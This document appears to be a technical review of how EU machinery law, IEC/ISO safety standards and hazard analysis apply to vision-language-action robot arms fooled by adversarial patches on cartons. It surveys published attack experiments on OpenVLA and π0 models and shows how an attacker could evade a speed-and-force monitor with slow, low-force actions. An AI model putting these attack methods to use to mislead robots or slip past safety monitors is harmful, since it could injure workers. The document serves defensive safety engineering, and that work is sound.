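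The third edition of IEC 61508-1 sets binding security requirements only for the hazard and risk analysis. Beyond that phase, the series sets no requirements for "malevolent action arising from a security risk". It refers readers to IEC 62443 and the ISO/IEC 27000 family for security, and to the technical report IEC TR 63069 for coordinating safety with security.

IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider an adversarial patch only in the hazard analysis. Once that analysis lists "the arm moves too fast towards the worker" as a hazardous event, the speed monitor must prevent it, whatever the cause. But engineers who don't consider patches may underestimate how often such movements could occur or miss some of the directions they could take. The standard also contains no guidance on making the model harder to fool.

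IEC 62443 applies to the packing cell because the cell has a network, user accounts and probably a remote maintenance connection. It fits the patch badly, since the attacker doesn't log in, alter a message or cross from one part of the network to another. Input validation wouldn't normally stop the patch either, because it checks that a value has the right format and lies in the permitted range, and every pixel in a photograph of a sticker meets both conditions. The committee behind TR 5469 mentions IEC 62443 only in connection with attacks that break software. A thorough security team could still list suppliers' cartons in its threat assessment, but it would find few technical measures in the series to apply to them.

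IEC TR 63069 covers how safety and security teams work together. It could help a company decide which team analyses the patch, but it is only advisory. IEC TS 63074 is more relevant because it covers security threats to the safety-related control systems of machines. A patch that misleads only the VLA model leaves those systems working. But if a camera with a trained network detects hands and stops the arm, a patch that hid a hand from that network would disable a safety function, which is the kind of outcome TS 63074 is meant to prevent. However, the specification draws on IEC 62443 for its approach to threats, so it probably offers little against a pattern on cardboard.

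### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Its requirements are binding. Standards are voluntary, but if a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers.

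Section 1.1.9 of Annex III, on corruption, requires manufacturers to ensure that connecting another device to the machine does not create a hazard. They must also protect software and data that are critical for compliance against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must record any intervention in its software. The section could apply if an intruder replaced the VLA model's weights with a version containing a backdoor, although a manufacturer that relied on scanners and brakes for safety might argue that the weights were not critical for compliance. A sticker on a carton does not corrupt anything in this sense, because the software is unchanged and the camera delivers an accurate picture of the carton with the sticker on it.

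Section 1.2.1 is broader. It requires control systems to withstand "intended and unintended external influences, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. It covers control systems in general, so it includes the VLA model even though the model performs no safety function, and it is not limited to network attacks. A supplier is a third party and a printed pattern is an external influence, so this section covers the patch more directly than any other provision discussed here.

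A manufacturer could argue that the attack was not reasonably foreseeable. That argument will be difficult to make for patches in general, because TR 5469 described attacks with physical stickers in 2024 and called adversarial examples a significant threat. It is easier to make for a particular site. A company that packs its own goods in its own plain boxes has less reason to expect a hostile label than one that opens cartons from hundreds of suppliers. The obligation applies only "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", and recital 25 refers to proportionate measures.

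Under recital 69, a machine should count as non-compliant only under conditions of use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A court would probably read this as concerning how people use the machine, and treat attacks by outsiders separately. Manufacturers could also argue that the recital excludes sabotage because sabotage is unlawful, but recitals explain a regulation and cannot cancel its provisions. If this one excused every unlawful act, the words about malicious attempts in section 1.2.1 would have almost no effect.

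Section 1.2.1 concerns hazardous situations, so the manufacturer does not have to make the model immune to attack. An arm that drops a carton because of an adversarial patch may still comply if its speed and force stay within safe limits. Where the state of the art cannot meet an objective, Annex III requires the manufacturer to come as close as possible. Nobody can reliably protect a VLA model from patches, but speed monitors and fences are well established, so the model's weakness would be a poor reason to leave them out.

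A less obvious provision covers work with a guard open or a protective device switched off, for instance to clear a jam. The control system must then prevent anyone from triggering a hazardous function by acting on the machine's sensors, deliberately or not. A VLA arm moves in response to camera images, so a hand or a carton in view could trigger a hazardous movement. The manufacturer would have to disconnect the model in that mode or provide other measures that keep the area safe.

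European standards bodies are preparing a harmonised standard, EN 50742, for sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1. They were aiming to publish it in October 2026, according to minutes in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a news page from a vendor of machinery safety software, reports that on 5 November the expert group approved guidance on the same sections. That guidance is not binding. The drafting group had not yet agreed on its text about AI in safety functions.

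### Frozen weights and "self-evolving" behaviour

The Machinery Regulation sets stricter rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". If such behaviour comes from machine learning and ensures a safety function, the manufacturer needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state to check products. Annex III adds requirements for control systems with self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy, whether or not they perform a safety function. These systems must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times.

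The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Most VLA robots run on frozen weights, which means that developers train the model beforehand and it doesn't change while the robot works. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that such models still count as self-evolving because their behaviour emerged from learning and remains hard to predict. In recital 54, the European Union lists opacity and dependence on data among its reasons for the stricter treatment. Intertek's argument matches these reasons, since a frozen network is as opaque as one that keeps learning.

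The regulation's wording suggests the opposite. It refers to self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches", and the word "self-evolving" would add nothing if training alone were enough. The general principles of Annex III also describe an evolution that the manufacturer can foresee when it places the machine on the market, which suggests changes after that date. Recital 55 excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen VLA model meets the first condition but arguably not the second, since nobody programmed its movements. On balance, the text favours excluding frozen models, although the regulation's purpose favours including them. Intertek sells assessments, so it has a commercial interest in the broader reading.

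This dispute does not affect whether the packing arm needs a notified body, because the VLA model performs no safety function. A trained hand detector does perform one, and if it counts as self-evolving, a notified body must assess it. If it doesn't, and the manufacturer sells it as a device for detecting people, the manufacturer may certify it itself, but only by fully applying harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The European Commission confirmed this at the April meeting. No harmonised standard for AI existed under the Machinery Regulation in August 2026, so for now the manufacturer would probably need a notified body under either reading.

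That assessment would not extend to the VLA model that moves the arm. In the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), the assessors agreed that when a machine contains an embedded self-evolving safety system, they examine only that system. A notified body could therefore approve the hand detector without examining the rest of the machine.

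The dispute matters more for the rule on task and movement space, because safety controllers can already confine an arm to a fixed space but can't detect whether it is still doing its task. A patch that made the arm put a box cutter in the tray instead of back on its hook would take the arm outside its task but not its permitted space. If frozen models count as self-evolving, the manufacturer would have to prevent this as well.

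Many developers also retrain their models and send out new weights. In recital 32, the European Union expects the original risk assessment to cover software updates that the manufacturer plans. A manufacturer that plans to update its packing arms every month therefore has to consider the risks of those updates before it sells the first arm.

### The AI requirements still to come and the Cyber Resilience Act

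Learned safety components in machines were due to fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, ended most of that overlap. The AI Act's technical requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the Council.

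These acts must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend that period by two more, so the Commission would need to adopt the acts by about April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. The acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, as well as its rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The provisions they must reflect include Article 15, which explicitly names inputs designed to make a model err, so the new requirements should address adversarial patches more directly than the Machinery Regulation does now. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by a French organisation that follows occupational safety in Europe, describes the change as a reorganisation of obligations whose effect will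 depend on what the Commission writes.

The new requirements may not apply to the packing arm. They cover only AI systems that count as high-risk because they are safety components or are themselves products under the Machinery Regulation. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Under recital 7, systems intended solely for automation do not perform a safety function, and the VLA model fits that description well. It might still qualify because its failure could endanger the worker. But the AI Act as adopted in 2024 also requires that the product need third-party assessment, and industrial robots are not on the Machinery Regulation's list of products with special assessment procedures. The VLA model would then probably not be high-risk, although a self-evolving hand detector beside it would be.

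The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including robots that connect to a network. According to Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities and incidents since 11 September 2026, and new products must meet the full requirements from 11 December 2027. They add that a breach can influence a court's decision on whether a product was defective. The Act mainly concerns weaknesses in robot software and communications, such as an unprotected maintenance connection.

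The Act arguably also covers adversarial patches, though this is debatable. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and a lawyer could argue that a model's susceptibility to printed patterns qualifies. Under this reading, manufacturers would struggle to comply, because the Act requires them to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and no one knows how to remove this one from a VLA model.

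The Machinery Regulation's rules on corruption and malicious attempts will apply almost eleven months before the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. In many of the position papers sent to the European Commission, stakeholders asked it to delay those rules so that the two laws would start together. In April 2026 the Commission foresaw no delay, and a manufacturers' representative suggested preparing a "Plan B" in case of unforeseen delays.

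## Hazard analysis and integrity levels for a policy that can be manipulated

A manufacturer concerned about adversarial patches will first consider them in its hazard analysis, and the method will affect which hazards it finds. The risk graph in ISO 13849 is used to determine how reliable each safety function must be, but it has no branch for an attacker. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) identifies unsafe commands rather than failed parts. It uncovers more of the ways that manipulated camera input can lead to injury, but it doesn't assign them risk levels.

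### The packing cell on the risk graph

An engineer begins a hazard analysis with the machine's intended use and foreseeable misuse. At the packing cell, the worker slits cartons beside a moving arm and will sometimes leave the box cutter in one. Under the guide to ISO 13849-1 by IFA (2017), the occupational safety institute of the German Social Accident Insurance, engineers repeat the analysis for each hazard under each task. That is manageable for a press with three operating modes. But a VLA arm can get a new task with every instruction, so its manufacturer would have to restrict the instructions or analyse whole families of tasks together.

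For each safety function, the engineer then reads the required performance level (PL) off the risk graph, a decision tree with three branchings:

- **Severity** is slight if the injury normally heals, and serious if it is normally irreversible or fatal.
- **Exposure** is frequent if someone enters the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, or spends more than a twentieth of the operating time there.
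- **Avoidance** is either possible under specific conditions or scarcely possible.

The tree starts at performance level (PL) a. Serious injury raises the level by two steps, frequent exposure by one, and little chance of avoiding the hazard by one. The guide describes the 2015 edition, but designers still determine a required level for each safety function under the current edition (ISO, 2023).

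Four hazards at the packing table give the following results. The ratings are judgements, and another engineer could defend different ones.

| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Avoidance | Required PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm strikes the worker's head | Serious (loss of an eye) | Frequent | Scarcely possible at full speed, possible at low speed | e at full speed, d at low speed |
| The gripper crushes a hand against the table | Serious (permanent damage to fingers) | Frequent | Scarcely possible at full speed, possible at low speed | e at full speed, d at low speed |
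| The arm drops a load on a hand | Slight, if the goods are light | Frequent | Scarcely possible | c |
| The arm hands over a box cutter blade first | Serious (a severed tendon) | Seldom | Scarcely possible | d |

Low speed justifies the lower level only if something other than the model guarantees that speed. Under IFA's guide, engineers count physical chances of escape and ignore any limit that the ordinary control system imposes, since that system may fail. The guide's example is a set of rollers that can't trap the operator's hand in normal running because they move toward it. A control fault could reverse them and draw the hand in. By the same reasoning, the lower level isn't justified just because a VLA arm has always moved gently near people.

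An engineer may, however, assume that other independent safety functions work, so a safety-rated speed limit justifies PL d for a force limit. The speed limit itself would still need PL e on the graph. But ISO 10218 requires only PL d for an arm like the UR5, and Hartmann and colleagues note that a standard for one type of machine takes precedence over a general standard where the two conflict. PL d is therefore the practical target for the cell.

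Designers may lower the required level by one step if the hazardous event is unlikely. They can support this with reliability data for the ordinary control system or with the accident record of comparable machines. In the packing cell, the ordinary control system is the VLA model. Nobody has such reliability data for it, and no comparable machine has a long accident record, so the manufacturer should not claim the reduction.

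This optional step is the only point where the graph could account for the likelihood of an attack, and doing so could lower the requirement but not raise it. Severity, exposure and avoidance describe the person and the movement, so they stay the same whether a coding error, a strange reflection or a sticker causes the arm to move toward the worker's head. Ignoring the cause matters little for blows and crushing, because the same speed and force limits protect against all three.

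The blade is harder to assess. Its exposure is rated "seldom" on the assumption that the arm rarely holds the cutter, but the model's output determines how often it does. A patch that made the arm pick up the cutter in every cycle would raise the exposure rating, and with it the required performance level from PL d to PL e. There is also no obvious safety function to apply that level to, since a floor scanner and a speed monitor can't distinguish a knife from a packet of tea.

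IFA's worked example, a guillotine for cutting stacks of paper, suggests that mechanical design can make safety functions unnecessary for some hazards. The guillotine's falling knife and clamping bar required safety functions at PL e. The knife could also cut the operator's hands while at rest, but this hazard needed no safety function because the designers mechanically linked the knife to the clamping bar, which shrouds it in the top position.

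The blade hazard can arise without an attacker. If the worker accidentally leaves the cutter in a carton, the instruction "take everything out of the box and put it in the tray" also applies to the cutter. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers this case because it includes hazards from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A supplier's hostile sticker fits that category poorly, because the supplier isn't using the robot.

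### The same cell under STPA

Nancy Leveson developed STPA from the idea that accidents result from inadequate control, of which component failure is only one cause. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) attributes many of today's safety problems to unsafe interactions between components that all function correctly. A carton with an adversarial patch is an example, because the camera, the computer and the arm all work as built.

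*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes the method in four stages. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure. Third, they work out how each command could become unsafe. Finally, they look for scenarios that would produce the unsafe command.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adopts criteria from Leveson's handbook that define a hazard more strictly than everyday use does. A hazard must be a state that the system should never be in and doesn't need for its work. "The worker is within reach of the arm" is therefore not a hazard, since the shared table is meant to allow it. Examples of hazards are "the arm exceeds its contact limits while the worker is within reach" and "the arm holds an exposed blade within reach".

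In the control structure, the worker instructs the VLA model, the model sends movements to the motion controller, the controller drives the arm, and the camera returns a picture of the result. An engineer would normally draw the camera as a feedback channel. But suppliers print the cartons that the camera sees, so they can alter this feedback, and an adversarial patch on a carton acts almost like a second instruction to the model.

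Analysts then check whether each command could be missing, wrong, mistimed, held too long or stopped too early. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) lists these and other possibilities. For the packing arm, the check might produce the following entries.

| Problem with the command | Example at the packing table | How a misled camera could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The arm doesn't back away when the worker reaches into the carton | A pattern beside the hand suppresses the model's usual response to hands |
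| Incorrect | The gripper moves toward the worker's face | A pattern shifts the predicted movement upward |
| Mistimed | The gripper opens while a load is above the worker's hand | A pattern on the carton triggers the response that belongs to the tray |
| Prolonged | The arm keeps pressing down on a trapped hand | A pattern makes the carton appear deeper than it is |
| Stopped too early | The arm halts with a load hanging over the worker | A pattern produces the output for a finished task |

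An engineer looking for broken parts would record that the camera may be dead, frozen, dirty or out of focus, but would miss a patched carton because it causes none of these faults. The ISO 13849 exercise is more useful here because it includes "the arm strikes the worker" whatever the cause. But the five entries in the table lead to different safeguards. For example, a speed limit helps when the arm moves toward the face, but not when the gripper opens at the wrong moment.

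The same check applies to the safety controller. Its stop command normally protects people, but it is unsafe if the arm is already pressing on a hand and the brakes hold the arm there. On IFA's guillotine, springs move the knife and clamping bar back up to free a trapped person. The packing arm would need an equivalent, such as a way to push it aside by hand after a stop.

STPA also suits deliberate attacks because it counts a command as unsafe if it leads to a hazard in some worst-case environment, and an attacker tries to create that environment. Analysts don't have to estimate how often it occurs. But they also get no ranking of unsafe commands, which is a drawback because nearly every movement is unsafe in some context for a model that accepts any image. STPA also requires a lot of expert labour, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* acknowledges.

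Senczyszyn and colleagues find that conventional STPA is also hard to apply to learned policies. It assumes that analysts can isolate a control action and its context, but a neural network spreads its control logic over all its weights. Analyzing every possible combination of situation and action quickly becomes intractable. The team therefore divides the mission into phases, tests the trained policy separately in each one, systematically disturbs its inputs, and uses the hazards it finds to retrain the policy.

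Their test case was a simulated delivery drone in a forest, with separate phases for take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. An engineer could similarly divide the packing job into grasping, lifting, carrying and releasing. They list disturbances that include random sensor noise, blockage of up to half a sensor's field of view, delays of up to five frames and winds of up to 40 miles per hour. None of the listed disturbances is a pattern computed to mislead the network, and a policy that tolerates heavy random noise can still fail on a small optimised patch. The packing-arm version would therefore need an attack search in every phase. Even then, it would offer no formal guarantee, a limitation that Senczyszyn and colleagues accept for their own method.

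Missing a hazard also affects testing because, under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the test data should include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis, in all its reasonable variations. If the analysis omits the blade, nobody will collect test images of it.

### Whether the policy could carry an integrity level itself

A manufacturer might want to skip the separate safeguards and show that the VLA model alone is dependable enough to keep the worker safe. No agreed development methods exist to support such a claim, so the evidence would have to come from operation. An annex to Part 7 of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2000) provides the arithmetic for evaluating such evidence, but it is intended for existing software with a record of use.

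Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$. The probability of seeing none in $t$ hours is then $e^{-\lambda t}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $\lambda$, the manufacturer needs a failure-free run so long that a system with rate $\lambda$ would achieve it no more than 5% of the time:

$$e^{-\lambda t} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t \ge \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

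For the upper limit of PL d, 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, this gives 3 million hours without a dangerous failure at 95% confidence, or about 340 years for one robot running day and night. 99% confidence requires 4.6 million hours. If one dangerous failure occurs during the test, 95% confidence requires about 4.7 million. IEC's table requires 30 million hours for safety integrity level (SIL) 2, which covers the same range as PL d, because it uses the lower end of the range.

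These numbers are large but not absurd. A fleet of 750 packing cells, each working 4,000 hours a year, would accumulate 3 million hours annually. The well-known pessimism of Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* concerned targets such as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for aircraft, which are a thousand times more demanding. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC highly recommends probabilistic testing for SIL 4 while recognising that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. PL d requires much less than ultra-high reliability.

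The conditions attached to the calculation cause more trouble than the hours:

- **The software must be identical.** Operators can pool hours from several sites only if every site runs the version for which they make the claim. With monthly updates, 750 cells are no longer enough, and the company would need 9,000 to collect 3 million hours before the next version replaced the current one.
- **Somebody must notice every failure.** A wild swing through the place where the worker's head was a moment ago injures no one and may leave no trace in the records, yet it counts.
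- **Past failures must not influence future ones.** Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, require software that keeps no relevant memory between runs, or that restarts from a known state. OpenVLA comes close, since it uses only the current image and instruction. A model with visual memory, such as π0.7, would have to clear it between cartons, and each complete sequence of images would then count as one input.

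Retraining a policy after it fails doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a command-and-control system whose developers corrected a fault after each failure. By the 40th failure, total running time was 22 times the average time to the next failure. By the 130th it was 70 times, because only rare faults remained. They also warn that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failure can rule this out. This is a more serious concern for a VLA model, because retraining it on one bad movement changes weights that affect all its other movements.

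Simulation could supply the hours cheaply. A thousand simulated cells running in real time would reach 3 million hours in 125 days. But this would demonstrate a failure rate only for simulated cartons under simulated light, with the range of labels the developers had thought to include.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The failure rate of software belongs jointly to the program and its inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood's definitions make this explicit. Let $D(d)$ be the probability that the program receives input $d$, and let $C(d)$ be 1 if its output for that input is correct and 0 if it isn't. The probability of failure is

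$$p = \sum_{d} D(d)\,\bigl(1 - C(d)\bigr)$$

Testing estimates $p$ for the inputs that occur in normal use. An attacker changes $D$ by sending inputs for which $C(d)$ is 0, while the program, and therefore $C$, stays the same. If such an input exists and the attacker can deliver it at will, $p$ can approach 1 even in a system that has just run for 3 million hours without a failure.

In a hypothetical case, the packing arm opens 20 cartons an hour, and one carton in a thousand carries a patch that reliably triggers a dangerous movement. That is 0.02 dangerous movements an hour, or 20,000 times the upper limit of PL d. The test record was accurate, but the tests used a different stream of cartons.

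Ladkin and Littlewood require future inputs to follow the same distribution as the recorded ones, "Not merely similar; but identical". Their example is software with a maintenance mode activated by a special combination of inputs. The operating history doesn't contain this combination because nobody uses the mode in normal service. At a new site the combination occasionally occurs, and the software fails each time, although the inputs differ from the old ones in only one respect. A footnote adds that a malicious insider who knew the combination could disable the system almost continuously.

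An adversarial patch works much like this combination, except that no developer put it there and the attacker finds it by calculation. A fault's rarity offers little protection against that kind of search. In data on some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once every 5,000 years of running time. An ordinary user can ignore such a fault, but someone with the model's weights can search for it directly instead of waiting for it to appear by chance.

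A failure rate remains valid under attack if the attacker can't influence the inputs it depends on. A contactor's rate still holds at the packing table because a supplier can't weld its contacts shut with a printed label, and the same is true of a speed monitor that reads sensors in the arm's joints. The VLA model doesn't meet this condition because an attacker can influence the images it receives.

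Security specialists routinely estimate the likelihood of attacks by considering who might attack and with what skill, access and motive. If a company can estimate the share $q$ of cartons that carry an adversarial patch and the probability $s$ that a patch causes a dangerous movement, then a robot handling $n$ cartons an hour will make such movements at an hourly rate of $\lambda = n\,q\,s$. The manufacturer can add this rate to the other failure rates.

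The formula is sound, and it can help a company compare sites and decide which defence is worth paying for. It also gives a shared model to the security and safety teams, whose separation Feng and colleagues question.

However, the estimate is far too weak to support an integrity level. At 20 cartons an hour, PL d requires $q \times s$ to stay below 5 × 10⁻⁸, or one successful attack in 20 million cartons, which a single cell would take 250 years to open. Nobody has the data on hostile cartons needed to estimate such a small share, and a few years without an attack would hardly narrow the range.

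The attack rate also varies, although the calculation assumes it is constant. It may be near zero until somebody publishes a working pattern for a popular model, and then rise at every site within a week. The attacks wouldn't be independent either, since one supplier could print the same pattern on ten thousand boxes. Unlike failing relay contacts, attackers also respond to defences. An estimate of attack likelihood is therefore useful for setting priorities, but it shouldn't be used to lower a required PL.

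A more cautious approach is to assume that the attack succeeds and calculate the consequences. Designers of safety functions already do something similar when they assume the highest speed and the heaviest load.

### Where the risk goes when a monitor carries the level

If the policy can't be assigned an integrity level, the robot needs an independent monitor that can. The monitor might limit speed and force and confine the arm to a permitted space, using its own sensors and hardware. The manufacturer can calculate the monitor's probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHD) and certify it to PL d. However, the monitor won't stop any hazardous action that its definition of danger leaves out.

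Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attack causes the policy to attempt one hazardous action an hour. The monitor watches for 95% of these actions, such as fast blows and excessive pressure. The other 5% are of kinds it doesn't watch, such as placing a blade in the tray. If staff shut the cell down the first time the monitor fails to stop something it should have stopped, the rate of unstopped hazardous actions is roughly

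$$R \approx h\,(1-c) + \lambda_M$$

where $h$ is the number of attempted hazardous actions per hour, $c$ is the share of them that the monitor watches, and $\lambda_M$ is the monitor's PFHD. With $h = 1$, $c = 0.95$ and $\lambda_M = 10^{-6}$, the unwatched actions contribute 0.05 per hour, or one every 20 hours. That is 50,000 times the PL d ceiling. The monitor's own failures contribute one millionth per hour.

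Replacing the monitor with one certified to PL e, ten times as dependable, would change the total only from 0.050001 to 0.0500001. Raising $c$ from 95% to 99% would cut it by four fifths. Engineers would therefore reduce the total more by spending the remaining budget on a longer list of hazards than on a second relay.

The comparison with PL d is inexact because PFHD counts losses of protection, while the 0.05 counts hazardous actions. The difference is small in this example, since a hazardous action would follow within about an hour of any loss of protection. Under the standard, the actions the monitor doesn't watch for are also not failures of the monitor, because a safety function concerns a specific hazardous event. The monitor could therefore meet PL d throughout the attack while the arm kept putting blades in the tray. IFA makes the same point about ordinary machines, saying that safety-related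 control systems reduce risk only if the safety function "was correctly defined from the outset".

One hazardous action an hour is a severe attack that staff would probably notice within a day, but the conclusion holds under much milder assumptions. In a cell that runs 4,000 hours a year, one attempt a month leaves the unwatched share at about 150 times the ceiling. The share falls below the ceiling only if attempts occur less than once every 50,000 hours, or 12.5 years of operation.

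The 5% applies to an attacker who causes hazardous actions without regard to the monitor. An attacker who knows that the cell limits speed and force will aim for slow, low-force actions that are still dangerous, and $c$ could then fall close to zero. Coverage rates are therefore open to the same objection as failure rates under chosen inputs. A manufacturer can't rely on a percentage measured in tests and has to check that each hazard has either a safety function or a physical measure against it. Senczyszyn and colleagues report a corresponding limit for shields (software layers that override unsafe actions), which work for known hazards but struggle with behaviour that the designers didn't anticipate.

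At the packing table, the speed and force limits address blows and crushing, but not the hazards from a dropped load or the blade. A spring-closed gripper would hold the load if the power failed, but it would still open if the model commanded it to. A raised edge around the tray and a rule that the robot carry loads only on the far side of the table would protect the worker better, because they keep the load away from the worker's hands whatever the gripper does.

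To keep the arm away from the blade, the designer could hang the cutter outside the space in which the safety controller allows the arm to move. The monitor already enforces this limit and would not need to recognise a knife. A worker could still forget the cutter in a carton, and the best remedy for that is probably a blade that retracts when the worker lets go.

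## Experiments that alter what the robot's camera sees

Nobody has measured how often a misled VLA model makes dangerous movements in a factory. The nearest evidence comes from experiments since 2024, in simulators and on real arms. They show that a suitable pattern in the camera's view can make a robot fail its task almost every time. Nearly all the experiments count only failed tasks, so it is much less clear how often the pattern makes the robot dangerous.

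Most of the tests use LIBERO, a simulator in which an arm handles household objects on a table. It has four sets of ten tasks. Spatial varies the positions of the objects, Object varies the objects themselves, Goal varies the instruction in an unchanged scene, and Long combines several steps. A run fails if the arm hasn't finished the task within a fixed number of simulation steps.

### Attacks with full access to the model

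In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used OpenVLA's weights to compute patches that covered 5% of the camera image. OpenVLA divides each action dimension into 256 bins so narrow that neighbouring bins produce almost the same movement. An attack therefore has to do more than cause a wrong prediction, which would be enough against an image classifier. For this reason, the team defined its objectives in terms of motion. One maximises the distance between the robot's action and the correct action, as a share of the largest distance the arm's range allows. Another turns the hand away from its intended direction. A targeted objective pushes one or more of the seven action dimensions to a value the attacker chooses, such as no sideways movement.

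Without a patch, OpenVLA failed in 12% to 21% of runs in the three easier sets and 46% in the Long set, and the average was 23.5%. Patches that maximised the distance raised the failure rate to 100% in all four sets. The direction-based patch caused failure in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the set, and the best targeted patch did so in 97.8% on average. The team describes ten trials per set, which presumably means ten for each of the set's ten tasks.

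Total failure did not require large errors. The actions deviated by at most 18% of the possible range, but a gripper that closes a few centimetres beside a bottle still fails to pick it up. The robot did move wildly in some runs, and with the direction-based patch its hand sometimes left the camera's view.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also computed patches on a version of OpenVLA trained on recordings of real robots, then tested them in the same simulator. The distance-based ones caused failure in 32% to 86% of runs. Lu and colleagues report total failure for the same objective, so the failure rate evidently depends on the details of the computation. Both teams label these results "physical", although the tests involved no physical robot.

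Some of the patches looked like the joints of a robot arm. Wang, Liu and colleagues suspect that models trained on one robot from a few camera angles learn to rely on the arm's appearance. This makes sense for OpenVLA, which receives no joint angles and has to infer the position of its hand from the camera image. A printed arm could mislead it about where that hand is. π0 does receive joint angles, so patches that resemble an arm might be less effective against it.

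In *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) changed every pixel slightly instead of using a patch. They attacked π0.5, a successor to π0 that also generates movements by flow matching. The attack tries to divert the model at each step between the initial noise and the finished movement, not only at the end. It also computes a new perturbation every time the model replans.

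On the main task, an adversarial change of at most 3/255 per pixel, or about 1% of the brightness range, reduced the success rate by 98 percentage points. The figure comes from nine random seeds with three trials each. Random noise within the same limit had no effect on success, so testing with random disturbances can't replace searching for attacks.

The effect depended heavily on the task. With a limit of 2/255, success fell by 91 points on the main task but by only 35 and 47 points on two others. With 1/255, the drops were 38, 2 and 5 points. Pan and colleagues studied one model in simulation and decline to extend the result to other flow-matching policies or real robots. They also excluded seeds for which the undisturbed policy succeeded less than 80% of the time, which makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out situations in which the policy was already unreliable.

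### Attacks without the model's weights

A carton supplier probably doesn't have the weights of the customer's robot. Lu and colleagues designed their transferable patch for this case. They computed it on OpenVLA and tested it on other models, with 400 simulated runs per condition. They optimized the patch to push the visual features away from their normal values and to draw the model's attention away from the relevant objects and to the patch. They also made it resemble words such as "open" or "left" in the model's internal representation, so that the image no longer matches the instruction.

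The patch worked well on models closely related to OpenVLA. On a version with an improved training recipe, the success rate fell from 98.25% to 5.75%. On versions trained separately for each set of tasks, it fell from 97% to 43.5%. The patch had less effect on π0, which differs from OpenVLA in its backbone, training data and method of generating movements. Its success rate fell from 92% to 86%, or to 83.5% with a patch computed on the model trained on real recordings.

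Transfer can be weak in practice, and even this small drop may owe little to the optimisation. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a patch of random noise lowered OpenVLA's performance by about five points. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary picture placed in front of π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs tokens, raised its failure rate from 14.5% to 20.8%, while the transferable patch raised it to 26%.

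Keeping the weights secret helps much less if the attacker can run the model and observe its output. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, put a patterned ball, six centimetres across, on the table of a simulated two-armed robot. They targeted two models, π0 and RDT. RDT has 1.2 billion parameters and generates movements by diffusion, a method related to flow matching. Using only the models' behaviour, they searched for a pattern that made the hands stray from their normal paths, change direction abruptly and fail the task. The search took about a week on one data-centre graphics processor.

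The team tested 13 tasks. On a clear table, the ball reduced π0's average success rate from about 77% to 37%, and RDT's by 32 percentage points. In a harder setting with varied lighting and irrelevant objects, the ball reduced success to about 2% for both models, though π0 succeeded in only about 36% of these runs without it.

Yang and colleagues did not test a plain ball. This is a serious gap, because unfamiliar surroundings alone halved π0's success rate in the harder setting. Some of the drop on the clear table may therefore come from the presence of an unexpected object. The size of that drop and the near-total failure among clutter make it unlikely that a plain ball would have done as much harm, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the ball's presence from the effect of its appearance.

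Han and colleagues did include such a control when testing their attack, DURA. DURA starts from an ordinary picture and uses an image generator to alter it so that it steers the robot toward a chosen action, such as standing still, but still looks natural. Using only the movements the model outputs, DURA caused failure in 86% of OpenVLA runs and 100% of π0-FAST runs. The ordinary picture caused far fewer failures, so the optimisation clearly contributed to the attack's success.

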